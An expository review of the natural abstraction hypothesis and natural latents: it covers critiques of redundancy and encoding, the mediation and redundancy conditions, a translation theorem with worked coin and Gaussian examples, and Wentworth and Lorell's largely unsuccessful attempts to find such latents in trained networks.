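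Chan, Lang and Jenner use a spinning gear to illustrate what discreteness rules out. Suppose the gear turns at ω = 10 radians per second and has a temperature of T = 300 kelvin. Its rotation speed is highly redundant. Steel 5 cm from the axis moves at 0.5 meters per second and steel 2 cm from it at 0.2, and dividing either speed by the distance from the axis gives ω. A single atom's velocity is not enough to estimate ω, because heat makes iron atoms jiggle at several hundred meters per second. Averaging over two billion atoms, which fit in a speck about 0.3 micrometers across, reduces the error to about 1%. The amount of jiggling in the same speck gives the temperature.

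A learner could also keep only the product ωT, which is 3,000 here. It then couldn't distinguish this gear from one that turns at 15 radians per second at 200 kelvin. Another learner might keep ωT², or any other product of the form ω^α × T^β. Only the ratio of α to β matters, since ω²T² carries the same information as ωT, but that ratio can take any value, so there is a continuum of possible summaries.

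Redundancy doesn't rule out blends of speed ω and temperature T, because anyone who can work out ω and T from a speck of steel can also work out ωT. So the claim about redundancy is that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, but not the converse. The hypothesis separately predicts discreteness, meaning that learners will keep speed or temperature rather than an arbitrary mixture.

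Researchers could test whether abstractions are discrete by training many networks on machines full of gears, allowing each network only one number per gear, and estimating the relative weights of speed and temperature in that number. Results clustered around pure speed and pure temperature would support discreteness, while an even spread of mixtures would count against it. The networks would need different prediction tasks, because a shared task might by itself determine the weights.

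Networks with room for two numbers are harder to judge. One might store ω and T, while another stores ωT = 3,000 and ω/T = 1/30. The second network holds the same information as the first, since multiplying its two numbers gives ω² = 100, and dividing the first by the second gives T² = 90,000. The two networks therefore score the same on any measure based on mutual information.

### The encoding problem

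Chan, Lang and Jenner use an extreme example of the same difficulty, a one-way permutation. This is a function f that matches inputs and outputs one to one, is easy to compute, and is infeasible to reverse. Because f(X) determines X, their mutual information is at its maximum, the entropy of X. Yet someone who has only f(X) has almost no practical way to find X.

Two networks can have the same information by Shannon's measure without representing the same abstraction. Suppose one represents a pair of primes and the other represents only their product. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. If the primes had many hundreds of digits, no published method would recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

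Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replace Shannon's ideal observer with one that has limited time to compute. Let X be n random bits and Y = f(X). For Shannon's entropy the order of prediction makes no difference:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y) = n

Here H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, is zero, and so is H(X | Y). Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to practical amounts of computation, the total uncertainty is larger when it sees Y first and has to work back to X. The gap grows faster than log n. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

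They found a similar gap in a trained network. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of cells, each on or off, based on each cell's current state and those of its two neighbors. Researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to predict the row eight steps later as well as is theoretically possible. When it had to predict the earlier row from the later one, it always fell short of the theoretical limit.

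If a layer is wide enough, the random weights of an untrained network will usually give different inputs different activations. Those activations contain all the information about the input, in Shannon's sense, including any natural abstraction a theorist might look for. A test of abstraction that measures this information would therefore give the same result whether or not the network had learned anything.

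Researchers can avoid this by limiting how they read the activations, for example by allowing only weighted sums. The result then depends partly on the limit, and the theory as it stood in 2023 gave no reason to prefer one limit over another. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that Olah's version of the universality claim avoids some of this trouble because it covers a network's mechanisms as well as its information. Wentworth fully accepted the criticism and said he was mainly working on encoding. Nayebi's theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees that one agent's memory can be translated into the other's but not that the translation is easy.

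Limits on computation may also change which abstractions a learner forms. Another of these recipes, rule 54, produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with plenty of computing power can apply the rule step by step and ignore the patterns, while a weaker one has to learn the patterns and what happens when they collide. Two learners could thus see the same data and differ because one has enough computing power not to need abstractions. Wentworth restricts his hypothesis to a class of learners that he says is defined partly by limited computation, but he has not specified exactly which learners belong to it.

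### The choice of variables

Before anyone can say that information is redundant across the parts of a system, they have to decide what the parts are. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. A simple version has four equally likely states:

| Position of particle 1 | Position of particle 2 | Center of mass | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
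| 11 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 11 | 10 | −2 |
| −9 | −11 | −10 | 2 |
| −11 | −9 | −10 | −2 |

The two positions are fully redundant, since either one reveals the other, and they share 2 bits of mutual information. The center of mass and the separation describe the same physical system, but their mutual information is zero. Knowing that the center is at 10, for example, leaves both separations equally likely. Physicists regularly use both descriptions.

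If a researcher lists every variable twice, all the information in the system becomes redundant, because each value can still be recovered if one copy is lost. An obvious fix is to count only information that many parts share, but Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of no principled way to decide how many parts that should be.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors some ways of dividing up the world. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a part. Variables that mix the states of five distant regions make no sense, and a learner's senses do not normally deliver such mixtures. How one describes the contents of a single region should not matter, as long as the test for redundancy leaves out several neighboring variables at a time.

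One of the three critics was tentatively unconvinced. It seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their center of mass and their distances from it, even though the center of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are. Many small changes of description, each confined to one neighborhood, can also combine into one that mixes distant regions if the neighborhoods overlap. The critic also doubted that leaving out several variables at a time would always be enough in a system with a limited number of them.

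Theorists have chosen the parts case by case. In *Natural Latents*, a later essay on the conditions that a natural abstraction should satisfy, the parts of a gas are its complete states at two well-separated times, and its energy is the information they share. For the concept of a dog, the obvious parts are individual dogs, but that choice is a problem because one dog may not show what dogs in general are like.

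Wentworth's appeal to locality is most useful for a network's input, where pixels have neighbors and words have an order. It helps less within a layer, because neurons often have no meaningful distance between them and each may feed into every neuron of the next layer. If a network passes activations on without first applying a rule to each number separately, a researcher can replace them with mixtures, as with the two particles, and adjust the next set of weights to compensate. This keeps every output the same but can change how redundant the activations are.

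## Natural latents: definition, theorem and a worked example

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to define exactly when two minds have the same abstraction. Their answer is the natural latent, a latent variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and that an observer can work out from any one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one, because it accounts for what the gas's regions have in common and can be measured with a thermometer in any one of them.

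### Mediation and redundancy

Take a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ (a capital lambda). The conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the number of bits that the two parts still share for someone who already knows Λ. Mediation limits this number:

- **Mediation:** I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε

The error ε is in bits, and the condition holds exactly when ε is zero. Redundancy has two versions:

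- **Deterministic redundancy:** H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε
- **Stochastic redundancy:** I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

In the deterministic version, either part alone must leave almost no uncertainty about Λ. In the stochastic version, either part must give almost as much information about Λ as both parts do together, but both together may still leave some uncertainty about Λ. For example, suppose Λ is the temperature of a gas, and we add to it the results of ten fair coin tosses that are independent of the gas. The stochastic errors stay the same, since neither region of the gas gives any information about the tosses, but the deterministic errors rise by ten bits. A latent that passes the deterministic test always passes the stochastic one with the same ε.

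Wentworth and Lorell usually write the conditions in another notation, and *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* shows that it is equivalent to mutual information. For a system with more than two parts, weak redundancy means all the parts but one are enough to recover Λ, and strong redundancy means any single part is enough. The proven error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so *Natural Latents* treats 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500 rolls each.

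### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads, with both biases equally likely, and we toss it an even number of times. X₁ is the first half of the tosses, X₂ is the second half, and Λ is the bias, which has one bit of entropy. The tosses are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly for any number of tosses.

Redundancy depends on the number of tosses. After one toss, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of one bias, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Three tosses all come out the same 52% of the time, giving odds of 64 to 1 and leaving 0.115 bits. The other 48% of the time they split two to one, and the odds are again 4 to 1. The average uncertainty after three tosses is 0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722 = 0.41 bits.

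| Tosses in each half | Deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic redundancy error | Information the halves share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.0055 | 0.99 |

In the long run each extra toss removes about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty. With 20 tosses in each half, the bias is very nearly a natural latent. With one toss in each half, the stochastic error is low merely because the second toss adds little information about the bias beyond what the first provides.

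The last column is also the mediation error of an empty latent, one that always has the same value. Such a latent can be recovered from any data, so its redundancy is perfect, but it explains none of what the halves share. With one toss in each half, its largest error is 0.10 bits, much smaller than the bias's. With five tosses in each half, the bias has the smaller error, 0.24 bits against 0.59 for the empty latent. A small error is therefore evidence of a meaningful abstraction only if it is well below the error of the empty latent.

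The parity of many random bits fails both conditions. Toss a fair coin 100 times and let Λ record whether the number of heads is even. Redundancy fails because either half of the tosses leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Λ, as do any 99 of them. Mediation fails because knowing Λ makes the two independent halves dependent. Someone who knows that the total is even, and sees an even number of heads in the first half, can infer that the second half is even too. Each error is therefore one bit, the maximum for a one-bit latent. The empty latent is exactly natural here because the tosses are independent.

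### The translation theorem

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions and still describe the world in entirely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can rule this out for one of its own concepts. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of X₁ and X₂. The two models give the same probability to every combination of observations, and each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent doesn't have to meet any other condition.

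In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies deterministic redundancy. Alice can check this condition without knowing anything about Bob's latent.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that both conditions hold exactly. Alice can compute her latent as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two always agree. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X₁ and X₂, because anything present at both ends must have come through it.

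Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob may choose a complete copy of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in that case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also copy X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too.

The theorem allows small errors in both conditions. If Bob's mediation error is ε_med and each of Alice's redundancy errors is at most ε_red, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose Alice's latent is the coin's bias, a one-bit quantity, and Bob's satisfies mediation exactly. With 20 tosses in each half, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the bias. With three tosses in each half, the bound is 0.81 bits, which is a weak guarantee. With one, it is 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing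 because the uncertainty can't exceed one bit anyway.

The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, meaning that every other mediating latent determines it. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, meaning that it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is therefore a function of the other. These functions may be infeasible to compute, so the theorem does not solve the encoding problem.

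### Noisy and continuous quantities

The coin is a favorable example because its bias has only two possible values. In the worked example in *Natural Latents*, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, and its bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She notes the median of each batch, which is equivalent to whether most of the tosses were heads. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

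In this example, the bias satisfies mediation and the median nearly satisfies redundancy, but neither satisfies both conditions. The median fails mediation because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common, such as whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The exact bias fails redundancy however long the batches are, because a second batch as long as the first halves the variance of Carol's estimate. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates that this gives her half a bit more information about the bias, whether each batch contains a thousand tosses or a million.

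Information theorists studied both conditions long before the term "natural latent" existed. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews two of their measures. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute exactly from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wyner common information is the least information that a latent can carry about X₁ and X₂ while satisfying mediation exactly. The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ always lies between these two measures, and *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) explains that an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

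Very little noise can make Gács–Körner common information, mutual information and Wyner common information differ. If X₁ and X₂ are copies of one random bit, all three equal 1 bit. If a fresh random bit replaces the second copy 1% of the time, mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but Gács–Körner common information falls to zero, because only constant functions of X₁ and X₂ are now certain to match. If the second copy is wrong 10% of the time, the three measures are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits, respectively.

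Exact natural latents are therefore very rare in noisy data, and approximate ones have a minimum error. For two jointly normal quantities with a correlation of 0.8, the larger of the two kinds of error is at least 0.16 bits for any latent. This minimum rises toward 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero when the two quantities are identical. An error of 0.2 bits matters little for a temperature known to ten bits but is serious for a yes-or-no concept. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests that this may be part of why minds use discrete symbols, which would fit Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete.

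### From stochastic latents to deterministic ones

The translation theorem requires deterministic redundancy. If Alice's latent meets only the stochastic version, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives the weaker guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's plus some independent noise. That result also assumes that the two latents are connected only through the data. But stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in a dataset, because one can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors not much larger.

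The claim is easy to prove when the errors are zero, since any stochastic natural latent then consists of a deterministic one plus irrelevant noise. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example of the approximate case. The temperature of a room affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose bumps. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, but if both appear at about the same threshold, either one shows whether the temperature is above or below it, and that fact is the deterministic latent.

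Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a general proof in April 2025 and published their own in August. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve its error bound and, after about 20 hours of work, found that one step was invalid. They tried and failed to prove the claim themselves, but reported in January 2026 that numerical evidence supported it. Even in the worst case their searches found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

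Lorell settled the question in August 2026 with a proof written with help from AI models and checked in the proof assistant Lean. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic latent. The constant C was initially 1,771, and others reduced it to 96 within weeks. Another Lean proof covers any number of variables, with a bound that depends on the number of variables.

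A constant of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. To guarantee a deterministic latent with total error below 0.1 bits, a researcher would have to find a stochastic one with total error of about 0.001 bits. The true constant is probably much smaller, but it is at least 1.948, slightly above the worst ratio that Harwood and Gillen found.

A stricter version of the claim, which requires the deterministic latent to do at least as well on mediation as the stochastic one while keeping its redundancy error within a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's, is false. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, found a counterexample. In it, X₁ is a random bit, X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, and the stochastic latent reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors that total 0.005 bits. The empty latent has a slightly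 larger mediation error, 0.531 bits, and any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times the stochastic latent's. As the probability of revealing X₁ approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit.

The withdrawn proof never affected the translation theorem, which starts from the deterministic conditions.

### Tiny mixtures

A more serious weakness is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of all observations. The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy but, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, not in this agreement.

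*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a cable carries a million random bits. The output X₂ equals the input X₁ if the cable works, and is random and independent of X₁ if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

For Alice, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is natural, with about the same error. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' distributions is only about 50 bits. This divergence is the average amount of evidence that one observation would give for the true distribution over the other. As messages get longer, the difference between the latents grows exponentially faster than the divergence.

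How much this matters is debatable. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the cable works, and a single message would show which of them is right. Commenters on the post said that a small amount of evidence, such as the result of a decisive experiment, should sometimes change how people describe a system. One suggested that sensible agents would keep "works" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent, instead of looking for a single latent. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and differ only in how likely they found each hypothesis.

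One partial repair is to build the latent by redrawing each part of the system at random, given the other parts. In the cable example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within roughly 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observations. There is a general bound for this construction, though it gets worse as the number of variables grows. In another version, both agents start from a universal prior, a mixture of all the hypotheses that a computer program can express, which no real network computes. Any divergence between the agents' priors is added to the error.

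Small differences between two language models' predictions add up over long texts. If the predictions diverge by an average of 0.05 bits per token (a word or word fragment), the models' distributions over 1,000-token texts diverge by 50 bits, as much as Alice's and Bob's do. The models' concepts may still match, but the theorem cannot guarantee it.

### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorem is about which latents determine which others and does not predict what a network will learn. *Natural Latents* links the theorem to network learning with two informal arguments, and Wentworth and Lorell say only that one should intuitively expect the conclusions.

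The first argument is about bandwidth. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has to leave information out, so it should often come to represent the natural latent, which is the smallest summary that keeps everything the observables share. The second is about missing inputs. A system whose conclusions must hold up when any one input is missing should rely on information that the other inputs also contain, and the natural latent is the largest summary of such information.

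Language models meet some of the premises. They assign a probability to every possible text, as Alice and Bob do for their observations. An image classifier assigns probabilities only to the labels for an image, not to the image itself.

A language model also contains variables that satisfy mediation exactly. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers. Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through that list, so under the network's own probabilities the list mediates between past and future tokens. In a transformer, the final activations at one position mediate between the text so far and the next token. They don't mediate between the text so far and everything that follows, because later positions can also use other activations from that position and the ones before it.

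However, mediation alone is a weak property. A complete copy of the input also has it, as does a wide untrained layer, and in those cases the theorem implies only that the natural latent is a function of the input. The bandwidth argument adds a testable prediction, that a trained network discards most of the information in the input beyond the natural latent.

The channel is probably not narrow enough for that. A layer with 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits at a single position. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes at most 16 bits, so in principle the layer could store 4,096 tokens word for word. The number of activations therefore does little to limit how much detail the layer keeps. Training would have to penalize keeping unneeded detail, and experiments are needed to find out how strongly it does.

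The premise about missing inputs holds for only some networks. Masked language models learn to fill in hidden words, but an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token from intact text, which doesn't directly train it to handle gaps. Even a network that handles gaps well may keep information that isn't redundant. For example, it could recognize a dog by its ears when the tail is out of view, and still represent the tail's shape when the tail is visible. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect networks to represent redundant information than to expect them to represent only that.

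Both arguments also assume that an informative natural latent exists for the data and that the networks divide the data into the same parts, which again raises the problem of choosing variables. The comparison with Alice and Bob is also inexact because two agents rarely learn from the same data, as a commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* pointed out. If their data overlap only partly, one agent may lack the latents it needs to understand what the other has learned.

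Another commenter thought the theorem's setup could become an experiment in which researchers take two AI systems trained on the same prediction task and try to match their internal structures, but was unsure what should count as a successful match. Researchers could use the theorem to form a partial answer. They would first find a variable that satisfies both conditions in the data, with errors well below those of the empty latent. They would then check whether a simple method, fixed in advance, can read that variable from both trained networks but not from untrained ones.

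## Attempts to find natural latents inside networks

Natural latents are defined by exact conditions, so a researcher can in principle look for them in a trained network. This requires choosing the parts of a system, choosing a candidate latent, estimating its mediation and redundancy errors, and comparing those errors with a baseline. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that completes all four steps on a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell have made some attempts, with little success, and other researchers have run a few experiments on related theories.

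### Measuring the two errors

The parts could be patches of an image, positions in a text, layers of a network, or several networks that receive the same input.

Layers are a poor choice of parts because they have an exact natural latent even in an untrained network. Let X₁ be all the activations at one layer, X₂ those at a later layer, and Λ a copy of X₂. The network computes X₂ from X₁, so either layer determines Λ. Given Λ, X₂ is fully known, so X₁ adds no information about it. Every error is therefore exactly zero. Using several networks as the parts has a similar problem. If each is wide enough to preserve its whole input, the input itself is an exact natural latent, whether or not the networks are trained.

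Positions in a text make better parts, but a typical language model lets each position draw on all earlier ones, so two positions may share information only because the network copied it from one to the other. It is safer to take the parts from the input, such as the two halves of a text or two distant patches of a photograph, and use the activations only to read the candidate latent. The patches need to be apart because neighboring patches share edges and textures.

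Adragna, a fellow with the agent foundations group Dovetail, points out that in a collection of dogs, every subset may have its own latent, consisting of whatever those dogs share. Twenty dogs have about a million (2²⁰) subsets, and the theory of natural latents does not predict which of these latents a capable AI system would learn.

The simplest candidate latent is a concept that people can already name, such as the topic of a text. The researcher trains a probe, a simple formula that predicts the topic from the activations, and tests its output as the latent. This method can only confirm concepts that people already know.

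The redundancy error is the easier one to estimate. The researcher trains a second model to predict the latent from one part alone and measures its average log loss, in bits, on new examples. No predictor can have a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, so this loss is an upper limit on H(Λ|X₁), on average. If the loss is large, the part may still contain the information in a form the predictor can't use.

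For mediation, the researcher needs a difference between two entropies:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = H(X₂|Λ) − H(X₂|X₁,Λ)

Trained predictors give an upper bound on each term, but subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the difference between the terms. If a predictor is too weak to detect what the parts still share given the latent, almost any latent will look like a good mediator.

Counting how often each combination occurs is no better. Suppose each part has 20 yes-or-no neurons that behave like independent fair coins, so the parts share no information. In 50,000 samples, nearly every pattern that occurs does so only once. The estimated entropy of each part, and of the pair, is close to log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so the estimated mutual information is about 15.5 bits instead of zero. Real layers have thousands of neurons with nearly continuous activations, so the entropies also depend on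 how finely the researcher rounds the activations.

The choice of error measure is also open. Wentworth and Lorell normally use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the errors in bits. After Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the proof about deterministic latents, Lorell (2025) proved a related result for the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. One can draw a new version of any latent using only the first part of the system, and the new version's errors are at most five times the sum of the original errors. This would be convenient in practice, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, so it barely distinguishes a latent that misses 20 bits from one that misses 1,000. Lorell was unsure whether to switch to it for everything.

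Finally, the errors need baselines. The empty latent shows how much the parts share to begin with. An untrained network shows what the architecture produces without learning, and random directions in the trained network show whether the chosen direction is unusual.

### Finding an unknown latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell's method can find a latent that nobody has guessed by redrawing each part of the system at random, given all the other parts. For example, suppose the system is three batches of 500 rolls of a loaded die. To redraw the first batch, one picks a loading that is plausible given the other 1,000 rolls and simulates 500 new rolls with it. One then does the same for the second and third batches, and the 1,500 new rolls together are the latent. They still reflect the loading, because every batch reveals it, but they don't keep the chance details of the original rolls.

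Wentworth and Lorell proved that this construction's redundancy error is an upper limit on its mediation error, so a researcher only has to check redundancy. They also proved that if any latent over three or more parts has mediation error ε_med and redundancy error ε_red, the redundancy error of the redrawn system is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. Redundancy here means the strong, stochastic version. A large error in the redrawn system therefore rules out every good natural latent. An ordinary search that fails can't rule them out, because it may not have tried the right one.

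They checked the calculation on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, using noise with half the quantity's standard deviation. If the quantity has a variance of 1, one measurement reduces that variance to 1/5 and all 24 reduce it to 1/97. A single measurement therefore gives ½ log₂(97/5) = 2.14 bits less information about the quantity than the full set. The redrawn system had an error of 2.13 bits, so no latent for this system can have both errors below 2.13/16, or about 0.13 bits. Under weak redundancy, where all but one of the measurements are available, the quantity itself has an error of only ½ log₂(97/93) = 0.03 bits.

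Normal distributions have exact formulas for all of this. For photographs, the researcher would need a model that fills in a missing patch with the right range of possibilities. For activations, the researcher would first have to model how they vary together, and any flaw in that model would carry over to the latent. The result is also hard to interpret because it is a list of 1,500 rolls rather than a description of the loading, and the researcher still has to work out what the list preserves.

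### Maximizing mutual information instead

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes an easier target. Let S be the sum of the latent's mutual information with each of n parts, and let C be the total correlation, the amount of information the parts share before anyone knows the latent. If the latent is a function of the data, then:

mediation error = C + H(Λ) − S

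sum of redundancy errors = n × H(Λ) − S

The data fix C. Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the largest S therefore has the smallest errors of both kinds. Changing the entropy lowers one error and raises the other.

For example, let X₁ be a random bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so C = 0.531 bits. If the latent is X₁, its entropy is 1 bit and S = 1 + 0.531. The mediation error is zero and the redundancy errors add to 0.469 bits. The empty latent has zero entropy and S = 0, which gives a mediation error of 0.531 bits and no redundancy error.

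S is appealing because each term involves only one part, so a researcher never has to estimate how all the parts vary together. But a single part may still contain thousands of numbers, and estimating its mutual information with the latent has the same difficulties as before, on a smaller scale. The post includes proofs but no experiments.

### Digit images, an image editor and fluids

Wentworth's first attempts date from 2022, before he and Lorell had worked out natural latents, when he was looking for information that remains relevant at a distance. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but this "basically did not work". He also ran some fairly simple checks on small networks trained on handwritten digits. In a network that generates such images, he calculated what he called "local" natural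 abstractions and reported that this worked quite well. He mentioned these results in his update that year, without a write-up of the experiments. He also said that theory was advancing faster than he had expected and practice slightly slower. He thought this could be a sign that the theory no longer matched reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet.

The largest attempt came after the idea of natural latents was introduced. According to Wentworth's *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor. They took a standard image-generating network and tried to find natural latents in it that a user could adjust. Others had built similar editors, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that each edit would change something a person recognizes in a natural way. Users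 would then give them steady feedback on the theory.

They deliberately took the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought the editor probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn from the failure. It did not work very well, and they learned little. Wentworth now calls the project "a pretty major mistake".

The shortcuts probably explain part of this. If an edit distorts a face, the theory may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong parts, estimated the latent badly, or changed the activations in a way the later layers can't handle. Researchers who take a shortcut at every step can't tell which of these happened. Using a network trained on pictures with known latents would have made it possible to tell some of these explanations apart.

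Wentworth and Lorell then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids at several scales choose by hand which summary of the small-scale motion to pass to the larger scale. A theory of abstraction should provide a way to find that summary automatically, and Wentworth thought an ideal version would make today's simulators obsolete. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. It would have tested the theory on a physical system rather than on what a network learns.

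One reader asked how to reconcile the disappointing editor with the digit network, which had worked "quite well" two years earlier. Wentworth answered that the two had worked about equally well and that only his standard had risen. With the digits, he had wanted to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", while he wanted the editor to do things like move one person's head.

This makes the 2022 result weaker evidence than it first appeared. If other editors can also move parts of an image naturally, the result doesn't favor natural latents over whatever those editors use. Moving a single head would have been a better test, especially if compared with an existing editor on the same images. At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no results from it.

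### The complaint about missing experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already pointed out the lack of tests in 2023. Wentworth had announced his project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis almost two years earlier, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but no major test had appeared. They thought ordinary interpretability research, which tries to work out what networks compute internally, was already making progress on whether different learners acquire the same concepts. They were not sure that Wentworth's theory was any closer to a major test than when he started.

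They offered the digit experiment described earlier, in which one network redraws an image pixel by pixel and another compresses it. They also suggested repeating it with images of a single digit. The compressed version should then contain only the style of handwriting, since the digit no longer varies.

Wentworth replied that he loved these ideas and had run similar checks on digit networks in the summer of 2022. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and was not trying to produce "some impressive defensible proof". He said he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form others could assess. For the details he had yet to settle, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing.

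One of the critics agreed that academics often put defending a result ahead of finding the truth, but thought more precision would also help Wentworth reach true results sooner. The critic warned that people can fail by thinking constantly about important problems without ever producing anything others can use.

Wentworth's approach is a reasonable way to choose between half-formed definitions. But it is of little use to anyone else, because without a write-up they can't repeat the experiments or compare the outcomes with a prediction.

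A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts sketched a test in which researchers would train a network to output a short summary of its input, such that the input's variables are independent of each other once the summary is known. The data would be something whose latents people think they know, such as a physicist's model of a magnet. A second network would then receive only the summary, and researchers would check whether it could label images or calculate physical quantities as well as an ordinary network trained for those tasks. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds strongly, the two networks should score about the same. The commenter predicted that ordinary networks would usually need training on several tasks before they learned the same latents, since a single task can often be solved with fewer latents.

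### Image models or language models

The digit networks and the editor both involved images, and Wentworth believes most interpretability researchers should study image networks too. He thinks the field's focus on language models is a mistake.

Wentworth studies networks to learn about patterns in the physical world, and he thinks pixels are much closer to that world than words are. If a researcher finds a statistical link between "human" and "dog" in a language model, it is complicated to work out what that link implies about living humans and dogs. A link between the human and dog parts of an image generator's pictures is more direct evidence, for example of where dogs tend to be in relation to people. Words are also already abstractions, so a researcher who starts with them skips the step from raw input to "dog", which Wentworth regards as one of the main things to explain.

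Several commenters on the 2024 update disagreed. One argued that interpretability is still at the stage of general questions, such as when networks split their work into separate modules or how they correct errors in their own activations. The commenter thought the answers would probably be much the same for any realistic training data, so it matters little whether the network learned from photographs or text. Wentworth replied that this was the problem, because researchers were asking about things inside the network when they needed to connect them to things outside it. He blamed the focus on language models for making that seem too advanced.

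Another commenter found images far messier than text, because a photograph is a grid of colored dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while words correspond fairly directly to concepts people already have. A third thought this supported Wentworth. Many of the simplest concepts are nouns, which the text already supplies as tokens, so interpretability researchers have little left to discover.

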